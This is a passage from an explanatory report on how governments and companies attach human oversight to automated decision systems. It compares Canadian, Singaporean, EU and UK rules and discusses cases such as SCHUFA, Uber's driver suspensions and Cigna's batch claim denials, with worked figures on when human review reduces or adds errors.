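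The assessment also gave outsiders little information for checking its ratings. By the researchers' count, only nine of the 65 risk questions called for a long written answer, although the 2025 wording includes requests to explain many of the ratings. The assessment mentioned bias tests and other safeguards but repeatedly noted that the documents were not public. Canada's National Research Council did review the system and praised its use of a decision tree, a model that sorts cases through a series of simple questions, as transparent. But the review was mainly about the modelling, and confirming that a model is well built does not establish that its impact on rights is small.

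### Harm to communities

Community impact is harm to a group that does not appear, or appears much smaller, when someone looks at the group's members one at a time. Small harms can add up to it. Suppose each wrong flag in the welfare office delays a payment by two weeks and does no lasting damage. An assessor would rate that harm as brief and reversible, which would be correct for one applicant.

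A rating of a single delay does not show the effect of repeated errors. With the error rates from the earlier example, an honest household in Northside that applies three times in a few years has a 41 per cent chance of at least one wrong flag, compared with 4 per cent elsewhere in the city, if the flags are independent. They probably are not, because the model is likely to flag the same households again. In that case fewer families are harmed, but some of them lose two weeks' rent money every time they apply.

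When a system's harmful decisions are concentrated in one neighbourhood, they add to the harm to people the system never scored. They also weaken informal help, because neighbours who would normally lend money may be short themselves.

Enforcement can also produce data that appears to justify more enforcement. Suppose Northside and another district each have 100 frauds a year, and the office has ten investigators who each find five frauds wherever they work. It sends six to Northside and four to the other district, and they record 30 frauds in Northside and 20 in the other. If the manager then assigns investigators in proportion to recorded fraud, the split will stay at six and four, and Northside will have 50% more recorded fraud every year, although both districts have the same amount of actual fraud. If the manager instead moves one more investigator to Northside every year because it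 has more recorded fraud, the gap will grow. This can happen even if every recorded fraud is real.

A tool like Canada's can arguably register such effects, because it names them expressly. The secretariat's description of the levels refers to the rights, health and economic interests of "individuals or communities". The tool also grades a whole system rather than a single decision, so an assessor can consider a neighbourhood. In answering its questions, departments must state whether particular groups will experience the worst effects, whether they have looked for variables that stand in for protected characteristics such as race, and whether they have consulted communities that the system will harm. A conscientious team that answered these questions about Northside would probably find the problem.

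The questions that grade severity are narrower than the impact levels they help determine. The ratings for rights, dignity and privacy, health, and economic interests all refer to individuals. The questions about reversibility and duration concern impacts "from the decision". The consultation section mentions communities, but it counts toward the mitigation score, so it can help lower the level but not raise it. Departments should compare performance across characteristics such as gender, age, race and disability, but the examples don't include where people live. No question covers how harms accumulate. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) does suggest considering "cumulative impacts of AI on individuals, groups or communities", but in draft wording on unacceptable uses of AI, which is separate from the questionnaire.

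The questionnaire captures feedback from enforcement least well. A question about bias in the training data could reveal it if the team knows that its fraud records reflect where investigators looked. Under mitigation, the questionnaire includes a question about whether the team will regularly retrain the model or review its rules. Retraining usually helps when conditions have changed since the first version, but here it could strengthen the feedback loop.

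An office can detect the loop only with data chosen independently of the model and the investigators' habits. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a system that sorts employment insurance work describes one source of such data, which is random manual checks of claims that the model predicts will not change. If the welfare office made similar checks in every district, with samples large enough to compare, it could estimate how much fraud each district has. It would also have to count its wrong flags by district over a year or more. It can start that count only after the system is in use and the department has published the system's impact level.

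## Matching the form of oversight to the impact

An impact level protects people only if a rule attaches duties to it. A checklist on human intervention from the EDPS (2026) gives the usual principle that oversight should be proportionate to the risk, more formal and "fail-safe" where the risk is high and lighter where it is low. Canada, Singapore and the EU have each built a scheme on this principle, but the schemes differ in what they grade and in what a higher grade changes.

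### Canada's dividing line

Under the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, systems at impact Level I or II can make decisions without direct human involvement. At Level III or IV, people must intervene at specific points during the process, and a human must make the final decision.

The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* describes the changes as improvements to transparency, senior officials' accountability, and testing and monitoring. Older systems had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to Etemad's (2026) *SCITUS*, a compliance framework for Canadian organisations. The Government of Canada's November 2024 consultation draft kept the dividing line between Levels II and III and described in more detail what people do above and below it.

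| In the 2024 draft | Levels I and II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual cases | Software may decide; people check quality and can override | A human reviews the output and makes the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Staff training | General, by role | Recurring, with technical content | Same as Level III |
| Approval of the system | Assistant deputy minister | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

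The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's guidance dated May 2026 still lists the extent of human involvement among the requirements that increase with the impact level.

In the draft, the two lower levels roughly correspond to human-on-the-loop oversight and the two upper levels to human-in-the-loop oversight. The wording for the lower levels does not specify when people can override a decision, so a department could arguably comply by correcting it weeks after it took effect.

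In Canada, the human review of individual cases is the same at Levels III and IV. The main difference is that the Treasury Board, a committee of government ministers, must approve the use of a Level IV system. Canada therefore adds human command for its most dangerous systems.

According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies to systems that support a decision at any point, such as by estimating the probability of fraud, even if an officer makes the final decision. The guide lists some exclusions, including the Canada Revenue Agency, which collects the country's taxes.

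Low-impact systems face almost no requirements. The Government of Canada assessed its software for sorting employment insurance work at Level I, so the rules then in force did not require notice to claimants or direct human involvement in decisions.

### Singapore's matrix

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework* (second edition, 2020) is voluntary guidance for companies. A company places a decision on a two-by-two grid according to the severity and probability of harm to the individual, then picks one of three arrangements: human in the loop, human over the loop (close to what others call on the loop) or human out of the loop, where nobody oversees the decisions as the system carries them out.

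Because the grid does not assign an arrangement to each of its four cells, the company must also consider whether the harm is physical, whether it is reversible and the person has some recourse, and whether involving a human is feasible. In the framework's worked example, an online shop can recommend products without human involvement, even if bad recommendations are common, because customers can ignore them.

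The welfare office is harder to place. The severity is plainly high, but the office could put its software in either the low-probability or the high-probability column, depending on whether it counts all honest applicants or only flagged applications. The software wrongly flags about 4 per cent of honest applicants, which looks low, yet 40 of every 100 applications it flags are honest.

Feasibility can conflict with the rest of the scheme. The framework gives high-speed trading and driverless vehicles as examples of decisions too fast for a human in the loop, and errors in both can be severe. A company that follows the guidance might therefore have no reviewer in cases where the grid suggests one. That is sensible if a reviewer could do nothing useful, but it also gives companies with very fast processes a reason to leave people out. Under the Canadian directive, a department with more Level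 III cases than its staff can read has to find more staff, slow down or do without the system.

### The EU's list

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, grades systems mostly by their purpose. Under Article 6, a system is high-risk if it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, or if its intended use is listed in an annex. The listed uses include assessing eligibility for public benefits, selecting job applicants and estimating creditworthiness.

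A provider can claim an exemption for a listed use if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares an assessment that a person will make. The exemption is never available for a system that profiles people, which means evaluating things like their finances, reliability or behaviour. The welfare office's fraud score would almost certainly count as profiling, so its provider could not claim the exemption on the grounds that a caseworker is involved. Under draft guidelines that the European Commission published in 2026, adding a human does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class.

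The EU AI Act does not divide its high-risk class into further levels. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, with measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign this work to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Apart from a special rule for biometric identification, neither article specifies when a veto is enough and when someone must approve each decision.

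These duties were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Parliament Approves Amendments to the AI Act* (McGinley, 2026) reports that the European Parliament approved a postponement on 16 June 2026, as part of a wider set of amendments, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions. The duties for listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027. Until then, deployers must still follow data protection law, and nobody can observe how Article 14 works when enforced.

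| | Canada | Singapore | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the grade | Points from a questionnaire | Probability and severity of harm, plus further factors | Intended use |
| Who grades | The department | The company | The legislator; a provider may claim an exemption |
| Effect of a higher grade | A human must make the final decision | The company chooses closer involvement | Oversight duties begin to apply |
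| Legal force | Binding on most federal departments | Voluntary | Binding, from December 2027 for listed uses |

The three schemes would treat the welfare office differently if they covered it. At Level III, Canada's directive would forbid the office to let a suspension take effect by default. Singapore's framework would let the office choose its form of oversight. A veto would probably satisfy the AI Act if the person holding it were well prepared and had time to use it.

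### The argument for grading

The case for requiring closer review as impact rises is intuitive. A wrong decision about someone's home matters more than a wrong decision about a song, so a person should review the decision about the home before it takes effect. This inference depends on four premises.

| Premise | What happens if it is false | Where the evidence comes |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can judge a system's impact in advance | Harmful systems get light oversight | *Human oversight of recommender systems*, where harm may build up from many trivial choices |
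| A reviewer catches errors | Review adds delay, and perhaps new errors | *What happened when officials and judges used risk scores* and *What experiments show about people checking algorithms* |
| The reviewer is free to act on what she finds | She notices errors and confirms them anyway | *When a human's involvement counts as meaningful* |
| Control near the decision protects people better than control elsewhere | The office spends its money in the wrong place | *Intervening earlier in the handling of a case* and *Intervening earlier in the life of a system* |

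Canada's questionnaire already gives some reason to doubt that impact can be judged in advance, because a department fills it in before anyone has seen where the errors fall. The EDPS (2025) lists two ideas close to the other premises as common wrong assumptions about oversight: that human operators have the authority to decide, and that combining humans with machines works better.

The premises also depend on one another. If a reviewer notices half of the errors but feels free to act on only 40 per cent of those, she corrects 20 per cent of all the errors.

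### Ten errors fixed, 48 made

The welfare office example, with figures invented for illustration, shows what such a reviewer would achieve. The software produces 1,000 outputs, 950 correct and 50 wrong. Suppose the office decides that the stakes are high enough for a reviewer to check every file, including the 900 that the software did not flag. She corrects 20 per cent of the 50 errors, which is 10. She also overrides 5 per cent of the 950 correct outputs, which adds about 48 errors. The number of wrong decisions therefore rises from 50 to about 88.

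This reviewer does better than chance, since she is four times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one. But correct outputs are 19 times as common as wrong ones, so she still introduces more errors than she corrects. To break even, she would have to wrongly override no more than 10 of the 950 correct outputs, or about 1 per cent.

In general, if *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and *w* the share of correct outputs that she wrongly overrides, review reduces the number of errors only if

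*c* × *e* > *w* × (1 − *e*).

In other words, *c* divided by *w* has to exceed the ratio of correct outputs to wrong ones. An accurate system is therefore harder to improve by review than a poor one. If the provider reduced the errors from 50 to 10 per 1,000, the reviewer would need to be more than 99 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one. This complicates the case for reserving the closest review for high-impact systems, because providers ought to test those systems most thoroughly.

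The office gets a much better result if the same reviewer opens only the flagged files, where 40 outputs are wrong and 60 are correct.

| | Reviews all 1,000 files | Reviews the 100 flagged files |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs among them | 50 | 40 |
| Corrected, at 20% | 10 | 8 |
| Correct outputs among them | 950 | 60 |
| Wrongly overridden, at 5% | about 48 | 3 |
| Errors left in the office | about 88 | 45 |
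| Break-even rate of wrongful overrides | about 1% | about 13% |

Her skill is the same in both columns, but the flagged pile contains more mistakes, so an override there is more likely to be right. A real reviewer would probably also override unflagged files less often than flagged ones, which would make the result in the first column less extreme. Field studies and experiments would have to establish whether real rates are near 20 and 5 per cent.

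### Raising the stakes

Suppose now that a wrong decision does ten times as much harm, because the payments are larger and the applicants poorer. The benefit of the 10 corrections and the harm from the 48 new errors both grow tenfold, so reviewing all the files does ten times as much net harm as before. The stakes multiply both sides of the inequality and cancel, so a high impact level does not by itself mean that review helps.

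Impact does matter when deciding how much time to spend on review. Reviewing the flagged files reduces the office's errors from 50 to 45. At 20 minutes a file, this takes the reviewer about 33 hours, or nearly seven hours for each net error removed. Many people would spend that long to prevent an eviction, but few would to prevent a bad song recommendation. The case for grading is right that higher impact justifies spending more on review, provided the review works.

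### When one error is worse than the other

So far every error has counted the same. Suppose the office considers a wrongly stopped payment five times as bad as a wrongly paid claim, and its reviewer is lenient. She releases 8 of the 40 honest applications that were flagged, but also 18 of the 60 fraudulent ones.

Her review raises the number of errors from 50 to 60. Wrongful suspensions fall from 40 to 32, while missed frauds rise from 10 to 28. If a wrongful suspension counts as five times as bad as a missed fraud, the total harm falls from 210 (40 × 5 + 10) to 188 (32 × 5 + 28). She releases 18 frauds to help 8 honest applicants, so her review is worthwhile if a wrongful suspension is more than 2.25 times as bad as a missed fraud.

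Checking all 1,000 files looks even worse than before under the same weight. If reviewers wrongly override the software on 5 per cent of the honest, unflagged applications, they suspend about 45 more people. Wrongful suspensions would rise from 40 to about 77, and the weighted total from 210 to nearly 400.

The harm from a reviewer's mistakes therefore depends on which way she can change the outcome. If she can only release people from suspension, her mistakes do less harm, though the office misses some fraud. Some systems already work like this, including the Canadian visa software that can find an applicant eligible but never refuses anyone.

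Other decisions need the opposite arrangement. Suppose software recommends which families a child-protection worker should visit, and 40 in 100 recommendations are again unnecessary. At the original rates, a reviewer who can cancel visits would cancel 8 of the unnecessary ones (20 per cent) and 3 of the necessary ones (5 per cent). This is an improvement only if missing a child in danger is less than 2.7 times as bad as making an unnecessary visit, which hardly anyone would accept. The reviewer should therefore be able to add visits, and perhaps should not be able to cancel them alone.

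An impact level does not help with this choice because it applies to the whole system. The welfare office and the child-protection service could both be at Level III, and both be required to have a human make the final decision.

### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

A defender of grading oversight by impact can answer that people want a human decision for reasons other than accuracy. The main legal reason appears in the 2023 Canadian directive's own definition of procedural fairness, under which the law requires more fairness as a decision becomes more significant and has a greater effect on someone's rights and interests. On this view, an applicant about to lose her rent support is owed a hearing and reasons from a person accountable for the decision, even if software would be right as often.

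*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a law review article, distinguishes several such roles. Besides correcting errors, a person may be there to justify a decision, respect the dignity of the individual concerned, take responsibility, or slow a process down. The article also describes the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into this trap when they respond to worries about an algorithm by adding a human, as if the strengths of the two would combine.

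The fairness argument is a good one, but it supports a different kind of review from the one most rules create, because a reviewer who only reads a score and confirms it has not given the applicant a hearing. If fairness is the aim, the office should require reviewers to speak to applicants and explain the result, and should judge their work partly by whether they do. The argument also does not justify a review that produces many more wrongful suspensions, since these can leave applicants without money for rent.

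### Detectability and knowledge

If a system's impact cannot show whether human review helps, a rule could grade systems by factors that can. One candidate is whether someone can establish that an output is wrong before the decision takes effect. Another is whether the reviewer has, or can get, information that the system lacks.

| Decision | Impact | Can a reviewer detect an error in time? | What could she know that the system does not? |
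|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping rent support because income records conflict | High | Often, from a payslip | What the applicant tells her on the telephone |
| Detaining a defendant because of a predicted risk | High | Rarely | Circumstances that come up at the hearing |
| Suggesting a song | Low | The listener can, within seconds | The listener's mood |

The first two decisions get the same grade based on impact, but they are very different to review. A reviewer can use a payslip to establish that the welfare software relied on an outdated income. A judge has no document that would show her that a 30 per cent risk of reoffending is wrong for the man in front of her, and if she detains him, nobody will learn what he would have done if released. She may still have good grounds to depart from the score, but she gets little feedback on whether her departures are any good.

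Extra knowledge can make a reviewer much more effective. Suppose the welfare reviewer telephones everyone whose file the software flags, and this raises the share of wrong flags she corrects from 20 to 60 per cent while her wrongful overrides stay at 5 per cent. She now releases 24 honest applicants and 3 fraudulent ones, and the office's errors fall from 45 to 29. But the calls can also mislead a caseworker, who may mistake a nervous voice for a sign of guilt.

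These criteria are harder to apply than impact. An office can estimate from its plans how badly a stopped payment would hurt someone, but it must measure its reviewers' performance to learn how well they do. Canada's 2024 draft would help a little, since it requires departments to document overrides and use the findings to correct problems. But a log of overrides does not show which overrides were right or how many errors the reviewers accepted.

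The office could test the reviewer directly by mixing in closed files whose true outcome it has established by other means. For the review of all 1,000 files, it would need to know that she wrongly overrides fewer than about 1 per cent of correct outputs. To be 95 per cent confident of that, it would need her to review about 300 correct outputs without overriding any, which would take 50 hours at ten minutes a file. For the flagged pile, where the limit is about 13 per cent, 21 correct outputs would be enough. These figures assume that she corrects 20 per cent of the errors, which the office would also have to test, using files in which the software was wrong.

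A stronger objection to grading by detectability is that it could reward providers for building systems that nobody can check. If a law required human review only where reviewers can find errors, an opaque system would need no review. Both kinds of criterion are therefore necessary. Impact determines how much protection people need, while detectability and knowledge determine whether a reviewer can provide it. Where the impact is high and a reviewer cannot tell a good output from a bad one, the deployer should have to show that some other protection works, or not use the system.

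## When a human's involvement counts as meaningful

A reviewer who notices a wrong output helps the applicant only if she can act on it. She may have no time to call anyone, or her manager may question her decisions only when she overrides the system. Under European data protection law, because of such obstacles, a decision may count as automated even though a person signed it.

### "Based solely on automated processing"

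Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, is authorised by a law that provides safeguards, or is based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

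Joint guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities say that an organisation cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement" and that its oversight must be more than a "token gesture" (quoted in *Meaningful Human Intervention*, a 2025 consultation draft from the Dutch authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens). A clerk who clicks "confirm" on every suspension therefore does not count, even though the clicks might satisfy the article's literal wording. An applicant whose file the clerk confirms unread is no better off than she would be without the clerk, so it would be strange if the click removed her protection.

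Human involvement varies by degree, but Article 22 either applies to a decision or does not. If the office's reviewer is just attentive enough, the office's decisions fall outside the article, and the applicant has no right under it to demand human intervention. A deployer therefore has an incentive to describe a weak review as meaningful.

Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed turning it from an individual right into a list of conditions for automated decisions. An early compromise text from the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, dropped that change, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by the digital rights network EDRi. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The existing article applies until the Council and the European Parliament adopt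 a new one.

### When a score is the decision

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. According to the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to reveal which factors it used and how it weighted them, calling these trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

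The German court that referred the case saw a gap in this argument. If the lender alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The lender would owe it, if anyone did, but could not provide it because SCHUFA had never told the lender how the score worked.

The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. As the National Law Review notes, the ruling rejected SCHUFA's view that any harm came from the independent decisions of whoever used the score.

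It is harder to say how strongly is strongly enough. As with the British visa ratings, a high refusal rate for low scores would not show whether a bank's staff follow the score blindly. It would be more informative to see how the staff handle files in which the score conflicts with other evidence, such as a low score for someone with a secure job and large savings.

The test also depends on how each bank uses the score, which the credit agency does not control. The same score could be an automated decision at one bank and only information at another, and SCHUFA may not know which banks are which. Still, the judgment puts the duty to explain on the organisation that knows how the score works, which a rule covering only whoever approves the final decision would not do.

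### Four conditions for effective oversight

The terms "meaningful" and "draws strongly" do not specify what an office's reviewer needs. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from the view that the purpose of oversight is to reduce risk. They treat "meaningful" and "effective" as synonyms and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions.

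Causal power means the human overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button may be enough for someone overseeing a factory robot, while a person checking university applications must be able to disregard a recommendation. A broken stop button gives no causal power, and neither does an override that the organisation ignores by default.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what could go wrong and which action would prevent it. The welfare reviewer needs to know that 40 of every 100 flagged applications are honest and how to check whether this one is, but she does not have to understand every calculation in the model.

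Self-control means that the overseer can choose any available course of action and carry it through. She lacks it when she is exhausted or when the job is so dull that a normal person's mind would wander, as it might while watching a fleet of self-driving cars that almost never need help.

An overseer's intentions fit the role if she wants to reduce the risks while giving other interests appropriate weight. Someone who is prejudiced against certain applicants could use overrides to make a fair system worse. More ordinary conflicts also matter, such as when a recruiter who has to fill posts with the highest-scoring candidates may not want to discover that the scores are unfair.

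These conditions help identify what an arrangement is missing. More training, for instance, will not help a reviewer who knows that a flag is wrong but has no button to remove it. The conditions are less useful for judging whether a reviewer is good enough, because much depends on the word "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave it vague, since different settings call for different amounts of knowledge and power. Only evidence about a judge's decisions, for example, could settle whether she has sufficient epistemic access to check a defendant's risk score.

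### The regulators' tests

The Dutch draft and the May 2026 checklist from the EDPS cover much of the same ground in more practical terms.

| Condition | Dutch draft guidance | EDPS checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Reviewers may overrule the output, and do so when necessary | The job description includes the power to override, and reviewers can halt the whole system |
| Epistemic access | Reviewers can weigh facts the algorithm lacks and broadly understand how it works | Outputs come with plain-language reasons and confidence scores; training uses known failures |
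| Self-control | Reviewers have enough time, and the work varies enough to prevent routine | Each shift has a workload limit, and reviewers have no other tasks while overseeing |
| Fitting intentions | Training does not steer reviewers towards the organisation's interests | Reviewers can halt the system without reprisal, and inquiries into failures do not look for scapegoats |

The EDPS describes its checklist as a tool for self-assessment, and the Dutch Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens notes that not every question will apply to every process, so neither document is a pass-or-fail test. The Dutch authority also does not set a minimum time per case. Ten minutes may be plenty to catch a misplaced comma that has hugely inflated a payment, but far too little to assess a family with three sources of income.

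Formal authority to override can mean little in practice. The Dutch draft describes Polish job centres that introduced software to profile unemployed people. Staff could correct a profile, but they rarely went against the software. According to their handbook, the system recorded every change, and one employee recalled a trainer warning them not to make corrections because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves.

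Sterz and colleagues also warn, more generally, that a reviewer who has to file a report after each override may let a doubtful output stand. This is a problem for the EDPS checklist, which asks organisations to record and analyse all overrides. Those records are valuable, but if reviewers have to explain only their overrides, agreeing with the software is always less work. Managers at the British visa centre in Croydon created this kind of imbalance by checking only the decisions that departed from the colour rating. An office could correct it by also asking reviewers to justify a random sample of their confirmations.

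The Dutch draft suggests counting overrides as a starting point for judging whether a review is real. The count means little without the system's error rate. Suppose the welfare reviewer overrides 2 of 100 flags. Since 40 of those flags are wrong, she corrects at most 5 per cent of the errors. If only 2 of the flags were wrong, the same two overrides could correct every error. An office that rewards reviewers for a high override rate will presumably get more overrides, whether or not they are correct.

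For high-stakes decisions such as withdrawing funds, the EDPS checklist includes independent review by more than one person, with a procedure for breaking ties. The effect of adding a second reviewer depends on that procedure. Suppose each reviewer, judging independently, would release 20 per cent of the 40 honest applicants and 5 per cent of the 60 fraudulent ones. If either can release an applicant, together they release about 14 honest people and 6 fraudulent ones, compared with 8 and 3 for a single reviewer. If both must agree, they release fewer than two honest people, so adding the second reviewer leaves honest applicants worse off. Two reviewers who trained together and see the same score are also unlikely to judge independently.

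In the checklist, the EDPS also concludes that a system has a deficient design if it needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, and that nobody should use it until the risks are under control. By this standard, the welfare office should hesitate to suspend payments because of flags that are wrong 40 per cent of the time, however good its reviewer is. It could still use the flags to choose whom to telephone while payments continue.

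### Uber's driver suspensions

The largest fine so far under Article 22 concerned a system with no human reviewer. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for how it suspended drivers in Europe between 2018 and 2022. The case started with complaints from 171 French drivers and went to the Netherlands because Uber's European headquarters are there.

Uber's software temporarily suspended some drivers when it suspected fraud. According to Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the triggers included taking unnecessary detours that increased the fare and accepting trips with no apparent intention of completing them. Low customer ratings could also lead to a suspension or, if they persisted, to permanent removal. The Dutch authority found that Uber had left these decisions to software and had not told drivers enough about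 them. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator CNIL, which helped with the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention" and notes that drivers could not earn money on the platform while their accounts were blocked.

Uber disputes part of this, telling Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that drivers could challenge them. It also called the fine disproportionate, saying it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one of the two grounds, so it doesn't show how many drivers the software suspended in total.

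Even if Uber is right about permanent removals, its temporary suspensions are still in dispute, more over whether losing a few days' work is a "similarly significant" effect than over who made the decision. The effect could easily be that significant for a driver who pays rent from each week's fares. Being able to challenge the suspension afterwards may shorten the loss, but a person then reviews the case only after the driver has stopped earning.

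The fine equals about 1.85 per cent of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover, and the legal maximum is 4 per cent, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Uber has appealed. In October 2026 the EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, noted in its summary *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* that Uber had stopped the violations and that no court had given a final ruling.

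The case shows how expensive it can be to have no human in the process, but it gives much less guidance to a company that employs someone to approve 500 suspensions a day. If Uber had done that, the Dutch authority would have had to investigate what the employee could see, how long she spent on each driver and what happened when she disagreed.

### Solely and primarily

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 counts a decision as solely automated if it lacks meaningful human involvement. Anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act does not define "meaningful" and leaves much of its interpretation to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, whose guidance on the new rules was in draft in 2026.

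British and EU law treat token human review differently. In the EU, a significant decision with no real human involvement is unlawful unless an exception applies. The British Act generally permits such decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. The organisation must tell the affected person about the decision and allow her to comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. A British company that admits its reviewers are a formality may therefore be able to continue if it provides these safeguards. This gives companies less reason to hide that a review is a formality, but it also removes some of the pressure to provide a real one.

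California's SB 947, a law on automated systems in employment signed in September 2026, distinguishes employers who rely solely on a system from those who rely primarily on it. An earlier bill, SB 7, which the governor vetoed in 2025, would have barred employers from relying solely on a system to discipline, dismiss or deactivate a worker. Employers who relied primarily on one would have needed a human reviewer to gather and examine other relevant information, such as personnel files or interviews with witnesses.

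A category for decisions that rely primarily on software covers the manager who reads an alert, thinks for a moment and fires the worker. She can plausibly claim that she did not rely solely on the software, because she thought about the alert, but she would find it much harder to claim that she did not rely primarily on it. A duty to collect other evidence is also clearer than a duty to be "meaningful", which she would have to guess how to meet.

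"Primarily" is also ambiguous, because software can cause a decision without being the grounds for it. Suppose an alert leads a warehouse manager to watch a security recording that shows an employee stealing, and she dismisses the employee. She would not have watched the recording without the alert, but the recording alone would justify the dismissal. If the legal test is what caused the dismissal, she relied primarily on the software, but if the test is what justifies it, she relied primarily on the recording. The second reading seems better because the employee can watch the recording and dispute it.

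### Denying insurance claims in batches

In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors working for the American health insurer Cigna had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software called PxDx compared the diagnosis with the treatment and flagged mismatches, which doctors could then reject in batches. At that speed, 300,000 rejections take 100 hours of work, compared with 50,000 hours at ten minutes each.

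A doctor approved every rejection, so the doctors were in the loop, and they had some causal power because each could presumably have declined to sign. But they lacked epistemic access, since nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. Fitting intentions would also be in doubt if an insurer pressed its doctors to save money. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens gives a hypothetical example of how an organisation's interests can hinder meaningful intervention, in which an intermediary tells its reviewers not to decide in policyholders' favour too often.

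Cigna has defended PxDx as a simple tool that matches codes and helps it pay doctors faster. This defence has some force, because a doctor may have nothing medical to decide when a request has the wrong code, and according to the Dutch draft, people can generally supervise simple rule-based software well. But then it is unclear why a doctor should sign at all. If patients were promised a medical judgement, the doctor has to look at the patient's condition before signing. An insurer that only needs the codes checked could let a clerk do it and say so.

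American courts have approached this mainly through what insurers promised their customers. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota allowed contract claims to proceed against UnitedHealth, whose members allege that it cut off nursing care using a program called nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement. The following month a federal judge in California allowed part of a lawsuit against Cigna over PxDx to continue. The judges decided only whether the allegations were sufficient for the lawsuits to proceed, not whether either insurer's reviews were a sham.

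Batch approval can be meaningful, since a reviewer could study 50 files one by one and then approve them all with a single click. Requiring a separate click for each file adds nothing if she reads none of them. Investigators therefore need to know which files she opened and for how long, rather than how many clicks the software required.

### Is there a right to a human decision?

Some people want more than a fair hearing. They think a person facing a serious decision has a right to a human decision-maker, even if software would make fewer mistakes.

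1. Someone who may lose her home or income has a right to have her own circumstances considered, as well as an interest in the correct result.
2. A score does not consider her own circumstances, because it treats her as a member of a group.
3. A human decision-maker can consider them.
4. She therefore has a right to a human decision, even where software is more accurate.

The second premise has some support in how credit scoring works. According to the CJEU, SCHUFA scores people on the assumption that they will behave like others with comparable characteristics. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens similarly says that algorithms reflect general patterns, while people attend to the individual case. In one of its examples, software flags a warehouse worker for arriving late, but her manager knows that she was at the dentist.

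But people generalise as well. A caseworker who has seen 20 frauds by self-employed applicants may be suspicious of the next self-employed applicant, perhaps without noticing. Software can also take into account more details of someone's life than a caseworker could consider at once. But a person, unlike a fixed scoring model, can recognise that something nobody planned for is relevant and find out about it. The third premise is therefore true only of a decision-maker who has the time and permission to do this.

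Whether the conclusion follows from the premises can also be disputed. Suppose software would wrongly refuse rent support to 30 of 1,000 families and caseworkers would wrongly refuse it to 50. Requiring human decisions would wrongly deny support to 20 more families, and it would be hard to justify this to them as respect for them as individuals. The legal scholar Aziz Huq has argued that a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" may be preferable to a right to a human one.

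A defender can reply that the 1,000 families also have an interest in being able to argue with whoever decides about them, and that a lower error rate does not comfort a mother who can see that the software has mistaken her for someone else. This is persuasive, but it supports a right to be heard rather than a rule that a person must make every decision. The office could let the software approve easy cases and guarantee a conversation to anyone the software proposes to refuse. The families who would have lost out under the caseworkers might then keep most of the benefit of the software's accuracy, if the conversations corrected more errors than they introduced.

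### The moral crumple zone

People also want a human decision-maker so that someone is answerable when things go wrong. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish warns that this person can become a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a human operator can absorb the blame for a failure and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, after which much of the criticism fell on pilots who had suddenly had to take over from an autopilot.

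By her argument, it is fair to blame a reviewer for a wrong decision only if the reviewer had enough control over it. Many reviewers lack the time, information or real authority to have that control. Yet managers, courts and the public tend to focus on the last person who handled the decision. Requiring a human signature can therefore shift blame from people who could have prevented the harm to someone who could not.

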